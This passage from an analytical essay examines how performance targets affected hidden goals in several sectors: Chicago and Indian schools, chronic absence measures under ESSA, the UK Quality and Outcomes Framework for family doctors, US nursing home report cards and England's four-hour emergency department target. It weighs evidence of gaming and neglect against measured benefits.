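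Pupils in Chicago got slightly better even at the harder maths skills, so schools there seem to have added lessons on the tested topics more than they cut lessons on other maths topics. Jacob also objects to dismissing narrow gains as inflation. A child who has learned to add fractions has learned something worthwhile, even if a different test wouldn't show it.

The evidence that schools neglected some subjects in favour of others is also mixed. Jacob found that scores rose two to four times as much in maths and reading as in science and social studies, where results carried no consequences. He concludes that schools shifted effort away from those two subjects. But scores in both also rose, and he had no records of how teachers spent their time. Part of the difference may come from test practice and concentration in maths and reading, which need not have taken any lessons away from science.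 The evidence for a shift is stronger for weaker pupils, who fell behind their classmates in science and social studies but kept up or did slightly better in reading and maths.

A Kentucky survey that Jacob cites gives more direct evidence about teaching time. Koretz and Barron found that elementary teachers gave more time to maths or science in the grades where the state tested that subject. Kentucky had added science to its target only in some grades, so teachers could still neglect it in the others.

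Some of Chicago's schools also changed who took the test. The share of pupils in special education, whose scores often didn't count, rose by 1 to 3 percentage points because of the policy, mostly in the schools with the lowest scores. More pupils also had to repeat the fourth, fifth or seventh grade, before they reached a grade where they would need to pass. The share repeating those grades was normally little more than 1%, and it rose to between two and a half and three times its earlier level. Some of these pupils may have benefited from extra help or time, but the policy gave schools a reason to hold them back whether or not it helped.

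### A bonus that helped other subjects in India

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had very different results. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2009) reports a test of bonuses for teachers in government-run village primary schools. In some schools, each teacher's bonus depended on how much their own pupils improved in maths and language, and in others it depended on the whole school's improvement. A third group of schools received extra resources of similar value but no bonuses, and a control group received nothing. Because the schools were assigned at random, the comparison doesn't depend on guessing what would have happened without the policy, as the Chicago comparison does.

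Muralidharan and Sundararaman report that the bonuses averaged only 3% of a teacher's annual pay. Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Teacher Performance Pay in India* puts the rate at about $14 for each percentage point of improvement. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of the control group by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language, according to the published version, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011). They also did better than pupils in the schools that got extra resources.

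The trial included two checks for neglect. For the check within a subject, the tests combined "mechanical" questions, which pupils could answer with a familiar procedure, and "conceptual" ones, which required understanding the idea. Conceptual questions are hard to coach for, and pupils in Chicago had made little progress on the harder skills. In Andhra Pradesh, pupils in the bonus schools did significantly better on both kinds of question.

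To check whether teachers neglected other subjects, the researchers also tested science and social studies, which carried no bonus. Scores in both were significantly higher than in the control group, when they should have been lower if teachers had taken time from these subjects. The advantage also lasted much longer than the few days over which workers in Fujian became careless. Children who spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses finished 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.3 in social studies.

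Spare time is one likely reason the same kind of reward helped science in one place and held it back in another. In a 2008 presentation, Muralidharan and Sundararaman said that a quarter of India's teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching, so more than a quarter were at school but not teaching. These teachers could add maths lessons without cancelling anything. According to a passage of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), the bonus doesn't seem to have worked mainly by raising attendance, so it probably changed what teachers did at school.

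Another likely reason is that reading helps children in other subjects. Slightly more than half of Indian children aged 7 to 14 couldn't read a simple paragraph. A child who learns to read can follow a science textbook and understand the questions in a social studies exam, even without extra teaching in either subject.

A simple formula combines the two reasons. Suppose a teacher adds h hours of reading lessons a week and takes a fraction m of them from science. Let k be how much an hour of reading lessons contributes to science learning, compared with an hour of science lessons. The change in science learning, measured in hours of science lessons, is

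h × (k − m).

Suppose k is 0.3 and the teacher adds five hours of reading. If all five come from idle time, m is 0, and pupils gain the equivalent of an extra hour and a half of science lessons. If all five come from science, m is 1, and pupils lose the equivalent of three and a half hours of science lessons. Reading and science are complements in this sense when k is greater than m, and substitutes when k is less than m. Holmström and Milgrom's model includes competition for the teacher's effort, which m represents here, but has no direct counterpart to k.

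A school with a full timetable has little spare time, so m should be higher there, and k should be lower where most pupils can already read their textbooks. This would explain why the bonus did more for other subjects in Andhra Pradesh than Chicago's policy did, but nobody has tested the explanation by varying the amount of spare time.

The incentives also differed. The Indian bonus depended on average improvement, so progress by any child counted, whereas Chicago's policies depended on whether pupils passed a fixed mark. Chicago also threatened people's jobs, which puts much more pressure on them than a 3% bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no evidence of adverse consequences, but a bonus worth half a teacher's salary might have had some.

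### Adding attendance to the target

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required American states to judge schools largely by test scores. Critics have often proposed adding other measures. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, recommended several, along with redesigned tests, attainable targets and a greater role for professional judgement. In 2015, Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), which includes some of what the old target left out. States must still count test scores and high school graduation rates, but they must also count the progress of pupils learning English and, as Brookings' *Reducing chronic absenteeism under the Every Student Succeeds Act* (2018) explains, at least one measure of "school quality or student success".

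Thirty-six states and Washington, DC, chose chronic absence for this last measure, according to Parent Center Hub's *Chronic absenteeism used by 36 states in ESSA accountability*. Chronic absence usually means missing at least 10% of the school year, or about 18 days, for any reason (Education Week, 2016). Measuring it reveals problems that average attendance can hide. In one school, every pupil might miss 9 days out of 180. In another, a quarter of the pupils might miss 36 days and the rest none. Average attendance is 95% in both, but the rate of chronic absence is zero in the first school and 25% in the second.

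The argument for this indicator resembles the one for Temple Grandin's count of fallen cattle. Children may stay away because of bullying, dull lessons or bad transport, so one number can reflect many things that a test misses. Lauren Bauer, one of the researchers who recommended it to states, told Education Week (2016) that schools where pupils feel unsafe would have to improve their climate to reduce absence. States could have used school climate surveys instead, but these depend on what people choose to report. Survey scores also left little room for improvement, since 90% of New York City's schools already scored at least 80 out of 100.

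Unlike the cattle count, chronic absence has important causes outside the control of the schools it is used to judge. Brookings' *Reducing chronic absenteeism under the Every Student Succeeds Act* reports that health problems and poverty predict poor attendance, and that high rates of absence tend to persist in the same schools. These disadvantages may therefore not average out over several years. An indicator based on improvement would be fairer to schools in poor areas than one based on the level of absence.

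Chronic absence is also a poor proxy for what Chicago's schools seem to have neglected. A school that drops word problems or shortens science lessons will lose no credit unless more of its pupils become chronically absent. To protect those parts of the curriculum, a state would have to test them, preferably with less predictable questions.

The 10% cutoff creates its own bad incentives. A school has a strong reason to visit the family of a child who has missed 16 days, but gains nothing under this measure by getting a child who has missed 30 to come back for the rest of the year. It could also mark a pupil present who came for only an hour. These risks follow from the measure's design, and it is unclear how often schools have behaved in these ways.

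It is just as unclear how much the added indicators have helped. Heidi Campbell's *School Accountability and Chronic Absenteeism in the State of Tennessee* (2021) looked for a link between the inclusion of chronic absence in the state's accountability system and the number of chronically absent high school pupils. Because the study was not an experiment, it can't separate the indicator's effect from the effects of other changes at the time. The pandemic then interrupted accountability across the country. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026), a review of the American research, notes that policies now vary even more between states than before, and leaves the effects of this period to future studies.

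Those studies will also need a measure of attendance that states don't use to judge schools. Schools keep the registers that states now judge them by, so a fall in recorded absence could mean that more children are coming to school or that schools are counting differently. Independent head counts on random days would help show which is happening.

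## Medical care scored on a list of indicators

Congress added a few measures to the target for American schools, but the British government had already given family doctors, or GPs, a much longer list. English emergency departments had a single waiting-time target, while from April 2004 up to a quarter of GPs' income depended on 146 indicators. The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), as the scheme was called, was one of the largest pay-for-performance schemes in the world. The money went to practices because most GPs work in small practices that they own and that contract with the National Health Service (NHS).

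The list included a wide range of indicators partly to keep doctors from concentrating on too few activities, as Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) explain in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*.

### How a practice earned its points

Seventy-six of the indicators were clinical. Of these, ten rewarded practices for keeping a register of patients with a particular disease, 56 rewarded actions by doctors and nurses, such as measuring blood pressure or prescribing a drug, and ten rewarded intermediate outcomes, such as blood pressure below a set level. The other 70 indicators covered the organisation of the practice and the experience of its patients.

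Each indicator carried a number of points, and in most cases a practice earned none until it had met the target for 40% of eligible patients. Above that, its points rose with the percentage of patients, up to a threshold that varied between indicators. According to *How do individuals’ health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply*, a point was worth £75 in the first year and £125 in the second, adjusted for practice size and how common the diseases were. In 2007 the maximum of 1,000 points came to about £31,000 per doctor.

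Doctors could also exclude patients for whom an indicator was inappropriate, for example because they were dying or could not take the drug.

Suppose an indicator carries 10 points, with thresholds of 40% and 90%, and a practice treats 65 of its 100 eligible patients. That is halfway between the thresholds, so the practice earns 5 points, or £625 at the 2007 price. If the doctors exclude ten of the untreated patients, they have treated 65 out of 90, or 72%, and earn 6.4 points. Excluding those ten is fair if they couldn't take the drug, but gaming if they could. A practice that has reached 90% earns nothing more for treating the remaining patients, though they may be the hardest to reach.

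In 2005–06, practices excluded an average of 3% of patients from measurement indicators and 13% from treatment indicators. Honest doctors would produce a similar pattern, since almost anyone can have a blood pressure check but many people can't take a given drug. The averages don't show how many exclusions were justified.

### Paid and unpaid care

To find out whether doctors neglected care that was not on the list, Doran and colleagues used the anonymised records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They started with 428 indicators of good care and kept 42, rejecting any that couldn't be measured from the records and any for which the medical evidence or the coding had changed substantially during the study. QOF paid for 23 of the 42. The 19 unpaid ones included blood sugar tests for people with high blood pressure and bone-protecting drugs for people with osteoporosis. If QOF paid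 for the same test because of a patient's other illness, the researchers left that patient out of the unpaid group.

The scheme started everywhere at once, so no practices were left outside it to serve as a comparison. Doran and colleagues instead extended each indicator's trend over the three years to March 2003 and compared it with what happened. They treated 2003–04 separately because practices already knew what the targets would be. A straight line would eventually pass 100%, so they extended the trend in the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of patients who got the care. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is about the same size as one from 90% to 93%.

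The table shows how far actual care was above or below the extended trend, in percentage points.

| Type of care | First year (2004–05) | Third year (2006–07) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurements (17 indicators) | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid prescribing (6) | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid measurements (9) | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing (10) | −0.9 | −1.7 |

In the first year, paid care jumped and unpaid care stayed close to its trend. The four largest gains, all above 30 points, were for recording whether patients smoked. This is easy to do, and only the practice itself checked it. By the third year paid care had levelled off and unpaid care had fallen behind its trend.

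An indicator can fall below its trend while still improving. In 2002–03, 46% of people with high blood pressure had a blood sugar test on record. Four years later 78% did, but the trend had pointed to 91%. After adjustments, Doran and colleagues count this rise as a shortfall of about 10 points. Eleven of the unpaid indicators were significantly below trend by the third year, but nine of these were still higher than before the scheme. The two exceptions were vaccination of people who have had their spleen removed, which fell from 29% to 27%, and a thyroid test that hardly anyone had been getting.

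Whether patients lost anything depends on whether the old trend would have continued. Doran and colleagues tested their method by predicting the last year before the scheme from the two years before it, and the predictions were close. But the third-year comparison requires forecasting four years ahead instead of one, and progress often slows once a practice has dealt with the easy cases. Six of the paid indicators were also below trend by the third year, which neglect of unpaid work can't explain. However, five of those six had reached about 90% and had little room left to improve, while most of the unpaid measurements had more. Some neglect seems likely, but the 5.6-point figure may overstate it.

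A few kinds of care that QOF did not pay for may even have benefited. Practices' recording of weight for people with osteoarthritis was 12 points higher than the trend predicted. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and found some evidence of these "halo effects". When QOF paid practices to record risk factors or give smoking advice for one group of patients, they sometimes did more of this for other patients too. These tasks are complements, since a nurse used to asking diabetics about smoking will probably ask other people as well.

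The review also found that unpaid care was a median of 1.9 points below trend after three years, but this figure comes from the same 19 indicators that Doran and colleagues studied, so it does not independently confirm their result. Across 72 paid indicators, the median gain over trend after three years was only 0.7 points. Most practices had passed the upper threshold for most paid indicators in the first year, after which they had no financial reason to improve further. They may also have been close to the limit of what was possible, or the first-year jump may have come partly from better record-keeping.

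### Seeing the same doctor

The clinical indicators were organised by disease, so they largely missed aspects of care that aren't specific to one disease, such as whether patients see a doctor who knows them. In a survey that Ho and colleagues review, patients reported slightly less continuity of care after QOF began, a statistically significant change.

Other studies in the review found that patients with conditions on the list saw their practice more often, and that the total number of consultations did not change. If both findings hold for the same practices, other patients must have had fewer appointments, unless people with the listed conditions were too few to affect the total.

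Less is known about what happened inside the consulting room. Doran and colleagues note that reminders about paid tasks appeared on the doctor's computer during consultations. If a man with diabetes comes in because he can't sleep, the screen may show that his foot check and cholesterol test are due. Both are worth doing, but they take time the doctor could have spent finding out why he can't sleep. In interview studies, many practice staff said that the focus on indicators left less attention for patients' own concerns. These interviews are evidence of what staff believed, and checking whether they were right would require comparable recordings of consultations from before and after 2004.

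Continuity would be fairly easy to add to the list, because appointment records could show what share of a patient's visits were with the same doctor. But a practice that earned points for a high share would have a reason to make patients wait for their usual doctor, even when they would rather see any doctor that day.

### When the payments stopped

A scheme's effects may also show when it ends. In 2014 England stopped paying for a large group of indicators, and Mark Minchin and colleagues followed 12 of them in a 2018 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to a summary in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023), recorded quality fell for all 12 in the first year, generally most for indicators about documenting health advice.

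Officials had chosen to remove those indicators, often because performance was already high, so the indicators may not have been typical. Scotland provides a broader test because it abolished QOF altogether in April 2016, to reduce GPs' paperwork and give them more time for patients, but kept collecting data on some indicators. Morales and colleagues compared 16 of these with the same indicators in England, where payment continued. After three years, ten were significantly lower relative to England.

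| What practices recorded in Scotland | Change relative to England after three years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Care plan for people with serious mental illness | −40.2 |
| Foot screening for people with diabetes | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure at or below 150/90, in five groups of patients | −12.7 to −18.5 |
| Blood sugar within the loosest of three limits, in people with diabetes | −5.0 |
| Flu vaccination, and drugs against blood clots in people with heart disease | No significant difference |

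These large falls in what practices recorded don't necessarily mean that care fell as much. Under QOF's rules, a patient with no recent blood pressure reading counted as having blood pressure above the limit. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, measures 90 of them and finds 80 within the limit, so it scores 80%. If it measures only 75 the next year and finds the same proportion within the limit, its score drops to 67%, even if nobody's blood pressure has changed.

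The table suggests that changes in recording explain a good part of the Scottish decline. The biggest falls were in the two items that practices confirmed by ticking a box. The blood sugar item fell much less, and its results come from a laboratory, so it depends less on the practice's record-keeping. However, Doran and colleagues had looked for a similar split in their English data and found no consistent one. A missing reading can still do harm, because if the nurse really has stopped measuring, some patients will have dangerously high blood pressure that nobody knows about.

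Payment also affected blood pressure readings. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that the readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those from the rest of the year, and were at the payment target.

Hospital admissions and deaths are better held-out measures, because practices don't record them for payment. By the third year of QOF, admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by about 8% for the listed conditions, relative to other admissions. This suggests at least some of the improvement was real, although other policies also changed in those years. Deaths related to the listed conditions did not fall faster than expected from a comparison with similar countries.

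Ho and colleagues found a median gain of 0.7 points after introduction and a median loss of 12.8 points three years after withdrawal. These figures don't show that the scheme left care worse than before, because Ho and colleagues measured the gain against a rising trend and the loss against steady performance, and used different indicators for the two. For the 14 groups of indicators with both kinds of data, the gain was 1.4 points and the loss 3.9.

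Practices seem to have been responding to the payments more than forming lasting habits. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and Aragón, 2024) studied checks such as cholesterol tests for people with serious mental illness. Uptake changed immediately when the indicators were removed from QOF, and again when they were reinstated.

An earlier withdrawal of eight indicators did no visible harm. Practices had earned points for them from 2004 to 2006, and performance on them held up until at least 2012. For seven of the eight, another indicator still rewarded the task indirectly. For example, a practice no longer earned points for measuring the blood pressure of someone with heart disease, but it still earned them for controlling it, which it could not demonstrate without a measurement. A scheme can therefore drop the indicator for a step fairly safely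 if it keeps one for a result that depends on that step.

### A shorter list in England

England has kept the framework but cut it back. By 2015–16 it had 54 clinical indicators, and almost all the organisational ones had gone. Morales and colleagues attribute the cuts to concerns about paying for documentation that didn't improve care and neglecting whatever was not on the list. In 2025 England permanently retired another 32 indicators. According to Primary Care IT's guide for practices, *QOF 2025/26*, the aims were to reduce administrative work and shift the focus towards preventing cardiovascular disease.

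The number of points rose slightly in 2026. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2025/26* (2025) lists 437 clinical points and 127 for public health. Its *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) raises the public health points to 145, for a total of 582, which is still little more than half the 2007 total. NHS England told practices in a letter that it wanted to support a shift from treatment to prevention. The text that Pulse Today published also mentions aligning the indicators with national clinical guidance. *GP contract changes England 2026/27*, from the BMA, the doctors' trade union, lists two new obesity indicators and says that other measures have been combined and simplified. NHS England imposed the changes after the GPs' committee rejected its contract offer, according to the BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)*.

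A new diabetes indicator requires practices to deliver all eight care processes that the guidance recommends. If a patient counts only when all eight are complete, a practice can't make up for a missing foot check with extra blood tests. But if a patient refuses one check, the practice would earn nothing for the other seven, so it would have less reason to pursue patients who are unlikely to complete all eight.

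### Report cards for American nursing homes

A shorter list had clearer side effects in the United States. In April 2002 the federal government began publishing about ten quality measures for each nursing home in six pilot states, and in November it extended this nationwide. It paid no bonuses for good scores, but families could use the measures to choose a home.

*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that nursing homes improved on the published measures of quality and got worse on the others. As far as Lu could tell, the homes had not cut spending on staff or other inputs to quality, so they had probably moved effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones.

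Lu's companion paper on nonprofit homes, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, covers 5,434 homes. State inspectors visit each home about once a year, check roughly 190 aspects of it, and issue a citation for each one below the minimum standard. The policy had not yet affected homes inspected early in 2002, and most states were not yet part of it, so Lu could compare the change in the pilot states with the change elsewhere. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems, one of the published measures, fell by about 1 percentage point from an average of 4.6%. Fewer residents were confined to bed. Three other published measures, including one of depression, did not change significantly.

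Inspectors meanwhile issued 1.2 more citations per visit. The increase was in areas such as residents' quality of life and the home's administration. Unpublished aspects of nursing care hardly changed, perhaps because some of them involve the same work as the published ones. Nonprofit and for-profit homes responded in the same way.

This is stronger evidence of neglect than the British figures, because Lu had a comparison group and because citations rose in the pilot states while they fell elsewhere. But Lu warns against concluding that the homes got worse overall, since the published measures may have been the ones that mattered most to residents' health. *Does information matter*, which used data from 1999 to 2005, found that the report cards were generally unrelated to quality, although homes with more local competition improved more than others.

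The improvements are also less certain than the deterioration, because nursing homes largely report their own quality measures, while outside inspectors issued the citations. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites research that found substantial nationwide underreporting on at least some of the self-reported measures.

Lu (2023) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* that the five-star ratings the government introduced in 2008 rely heavily on inspectors' citations. Those citations had revealed the neglect, and the ratings made them part of the target. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* finds that homes improve in several important ways for an inspection, but nearly all of the changes disappear as soon as it is over. The ratings still help to tell better homes from worse ones, but they probably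 overstate the quality of all of them.

### Coverage, paperwork and attention

In Britain, most care that wasn't tied to payment kept improving, though more slowly than before. The length of the list may be one reason it kept improving. The 146 indicators gave practices some reason to attend to many of the common chronic diseases, whereas the ten published measures for nursing homes left out most of a home's work. But the two schemes differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

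That coverage was expensive, with QOF costing about £1 billion a year in England according to HSJ, a British magazine about the health service. The points were also not concentrated where they could do the most good. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments with estimates of the lives that each kind of care could save, and found no relationship. Poor weights probably lowered the list's congruity, as they may have done for the plumbing distributor's scorecard.

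Someone also has to enter the data for every indicator, and each one adds another reminder to the consultation. A patient with diabetes, heart failure and depression comes under three sets of indicators, but may most need someone to coordinate the treatments and decide which drugs to stop. Ho and colleagues doubt that indicators tied to single diseases can do much to support that work. This gap is more serious than it was in 2004 because more older people now have several illnesses.

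In Tower Hamlets, in east London, local health officials let practices leave QOF without losing money and join a local scheme that promoted more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, report that 29 of the 36 practices left, and that this led to a small but statistically significant drop in performance, as measured by QOF's own data. The drop could be worth accepting if patients got more of their doctor's attention in return, but the study would have had to ask patients to find that out.

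## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

While family doctors had a list of indicators to meet, the government judged English emergency departments mainly by one number. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in November 2010.

The four-hour target is a good place to look for harm to unmeasured goals because it left out so much. It didn't measure whether the diagnosis was right, whether anyone relieved the patient's pain, or whether the patient was alive a month later. It also didn't measure how far past four hours a patient stayed, so one who left after four hours and one minute counted the same as one who left after twelve hours.

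Hospitals were under intense pressure to meet the four-hour target. In the early 2000s each NHS trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals, received a published rating of up to three stars, which depended heavily on a few key targets. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror", because managers of trusts that did badly faced public shaming and risked losing their jobs. Hospitals that met the four-hour target early received extra money for investment. Fines were introduced later. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, report that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the 95% mark in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, but earned only about $140 from the average emergency patient. Departments also installed software that tracked every patient's waiting time, and a medical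 student wrote that a patient's name would light up on the board after three hours.

The recorded share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were coming.

### Ways to beat the clock

Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals gamed the target. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until the department was confident it could deal with them in time. This kept the ambulances from answering other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which a patient died. Under a related target, hospitals had to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some did so by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds. Doctors also told the British Medical Association that hospitals had drafted in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while officials were measuring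 performance.

These tricks differ in how much harm they do. Patients who came while the extra staff were there did get faster care, though their waits gave a misleading picture of the rest of the year. Patients waiting in ambulances outside got no benefit.

The best-known sign of gaming is a spike in departures just before four hours, but this spike could have several causes. Clerks may have recorded false times. Staff may have hurried patients who would otherwise have stayed for five hours, or let patients who could have left after three hours wait a little longer because earlier departures earned no extra credit.

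False times were a serious problem in the ambulance service, which had its own target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Investigators found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. False times seem to have been much rarer in emergency departments by 2011. Gruber and colleagues looked at the last digit of each recorded wait, since genuine times should end in each digit about equally often, and concluded that fewer than 1% of records were likely to be wrong. This test would miss invented times whose last digits were suitably random. But many hospitals narrowly missed the target and paid the fines, which they probably would not have done if falsifying times had been easy.

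Patient surveys provide a rough measure of waits that was not itself a target. In 2004–05, hospitals officially dealt with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported leaving within that time. Gaming need not explain the whole gap, because patients may misjudge the time or count minutes spent in an ambulance. The surveyed share had been 69% in 2002–03, so by patients' accounts waits had improved, though probably by less than the official figures suggested.

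### Searching for damage to other care

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for gaming and for neglect, which they call effort substitution. Using data from all 155 English hospital trusts, they found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted.

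Friedman and Kelman's companion paper, *Effort as Investment* (2007), gives some evidence against the suspicion that hospitals improved only while officials were watching. The government had offered a series of rewards for performance during limited periods. If hospitals had merely brought in temporary staff, performance should have fallen back once each period ended. Friedman and Kelman found that performance was also better before and after the rewarded periods. They explain this with a model in which hospitals invest in skills and better routines that keep helping when no reward is offered. Here too, they found little sign that hospitals had taken effort away from unrewarded aspects of care.

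The main weakness of this evidence is that the target applied to every hospital in England, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. Researchers can also detect neglect only in things that hospitals record. For example, if nurses no longer had time to explain wound care, this would barely show up in the data unless enough patients came back with infections.

Extra money may be part of the explanation. NHS budgets were growing quickly in these years, and departments took on more staff. A hospital that hires another doctor can shorten waits without taking a doctor away from other patients, much as the village teachers in Andhra Pradesh could add reading lessons without cancelling science. The same target might have done more damage in a hospital with a fixed budget.

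By contrast, the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want* describes a study of waiting times in 161 NHS trusts, which found that those with shorter average waits had more patients readmitted. Full hospitals may shorten waits by sending some people home too early. The finding is only a correlation, though, and it concerns NHS waiting targets in general.

Bevan and Hood describe a much more serious case at an eye clinic. The clinic had a waiting-time target for new patients but none for follow-up appointments, so it met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Seeing new patients and seeing returning ones were close substitutes because both used the same appointment slots.

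### Did more patients survive?

Gruber and colleagues had records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to death records. Because they had no comparable data from before the target and no exempt hospitals, they used the spike at four hours to estimate what would have happened without the deadline.

They counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts below 180 minutes and above 400 minutes, where they assumed the target had no effect, and extended it across the gap. Far more patients left in the fourth hour than the curve predicted, and correspondingly fewer left later. The surplus was patients whom the hospital moved forward to meet the deadline.

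Comparing death rates on either side of four hours would be misleading, because patients who stay longer tend to be more ill. Moving some of them into the fourth hour should raise the death rate there even if the target does them no harm. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the rate they would expect from this mixing alone:

expected rate = ρ × A + (1 − ρ) × B.

Here ρ is the share of fourth-hour patients who would have left in that hour anyway. Without the target, the death rate would be A for those patients and B for the ones who would have left later. The effect of the target is the difference between the expected death rate and the actual one.

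Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients leaving in the fourth hour would have left then without the target, and that 2% of them die. The hospital hurried the other 40 because of the target, and 4% of them would have died without it. If hurrying them had no effect on deaths, the death rate for all 100 would be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.8%. If the actual rate is 2.4%, the target has reduced deaths by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. The 60 and 40 are invented, but Gruber and colleagues estimated the same reduction in deaths within 30 days.

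The target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the 180-to-400-minute range, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from after the four-hour deadline to before it. The table shows what happened to the treatment and survival of patients who left in the fourth hour.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the target | Relative to the expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Admission to a ward | +4.6 percentage points | +12% |
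| Tests in the emergency department | +0.1 per patient | +5% |
| Cost of hospital care over 30 days | about +$129 per patient | +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |
| Deaths within a year | slightly smaller in percentage points | −3% |

The extra admissions look like gaming, since patients did not have significantly more procedures or longer stays as a result. Hospitals probably made many of these admissions to stop the four-hour clock, and the government paid for them. Even so, Gruber and colleagues estimate that each year of life saved cost about $43,000, cautiously assuming that survivors gained only one year. A summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of them worked, estimates that the target prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13. The journal version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), keeps the estimates of 21 minutes and 14%.

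### How far to trust the estimate

This is a remarkably large benefit for so little time saved. In the example above, if only the 40 hurried patients benefited, saving about an hour each must have cut their death rate from 4% to 3%.

The result depends on the hurried patients being typical of everyone who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. If staff hurried only the more stable ones, while people who suddenly got worse stayed behind, the fourth hour would look safer even if the target had saved nobody. Gruber and colleagues tested for this using patient characteristics that the target can't change. The hurried patients were about as old as expected, and about as likely as expected to have come by ambulance. Their past health was slightly worse than expected, which would make the estimated benefit too small. Staff also had little chance to choose, since a typical department had only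 three or four patients nearing the deadline at once and about as many doctors on duty.

These tests are reassuring but not decisive. Age, sex, past illness and arrival by ambulance together explain only 6% of the variation in who dies, partly because death is rare and hard to predict. Doctors who see the patients know much more about who is in danger.

The other main assumption is that patients who left within three hours were unaffected. Gruber and colleagues checked this by looking at how long new arrivals waited when many people in the queue were close to four hours. New patients who were likely to leave within three hours waited no longer than expected from the overall length of the queue. But those likely to need more than three hours did wait longer than expected, because doctors put patients who were about to breach the limit ahead of them.

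The estimate also covers only the effect of the deadline in 2011–13, given the staffing and software at the time. It doesn't include any good or harm hospitals did when they first reorganised their departments to meet the target.

Gruber and colleagues then asked whether shorter waits or extra admissions had saved the lives. They first compared 36 groups of diagnoses. In the more serious groups, the target reduced waits and deaths by more than in the others, but raised admissions by no more. This is weak evidence on its own, since there are more deaths to prevent among seriously ill patients. The second comparison is more useful. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but waits and deaths fell by about as much as usual. Most of the fall in deaths was also in conditions known to benefit from quick treatment. In a summary for VoxEU, they say that these patterns strongly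 suggest that shorter waits were responsible, but don't establish cause and effect.

Other research makes it plausible that shorter waits benefit patients. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) discusses a study of two years of complete English data, in which patients who waited much longer than four hours for admission were notably more likely to die. According to Open Forum, a study of 16 Australian hospitals found that a four-hour rule reduced crowding, but it was uncertain whether fewer patients died within 30 days.

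### Gaming that comes with a benefit

Bevan and Hood's evidence of gaming is compatible with the evidence that the target saved lives. Suppose 100 patients would otherwise have stayed past four hours. The hospital gets 70 of them a diagnosis and a decision an hour sooner, and deals with the other 30 by moving their trolleys into a corridor or admitting them for no medical reason. The official figures improve by 100 patients, but only 70 are better off. An inspection of how the hospital handled the 30 would find gaming, even if faster care for the 70 had reduced deaths.

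The four-hour target benefits some patients because waiting can itself be harmful. Someone with a serious infection or a blood clot gets worse while untreated, so time in the department is partly a measure of danger. Reducing delays to meet the target therefore also helps prevent deaths, which the target doesn't measure.

This works only while there is delay to remove. A doctor under a four-hour limit can order a scan earlier or press a ward to take a patient. Under a one-hour limit, the same doctor might have to skip the scan. Speed would then come at the expense of survival, and the estimates from 2011–13 can't show how short the limit would have to be for that to happen.

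### Mid Staffordshire

The most notorious failure of this period was at the Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran a hospital in Stafford. An inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis examined care there between January 2005 and March 2009 and reported in 2010. It heard of patients left without help to eat, drink or reach a toilet. The health care regulator had already found that doctors in the emergency department sometimes had to leave seriously ill patients and attend to less urgent ones who were about to exceed the four-hour target.

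Critics had feared this kind of neglect, and it shows that managers can pursue targets while basic care collapses. Bevan and Hood had warned in 2006 that a trust could have three stars and still contain "a scandalously poor clinical service".

But the inquiry can't show how often the target had this effect. Francis examined Stafford because its care was so bad, while around 150 other trusts worked to the same target. Stafford's managers had also cut staff to save money, and short staffing leads to neglect on wards with or without a deadline in the emergency department.

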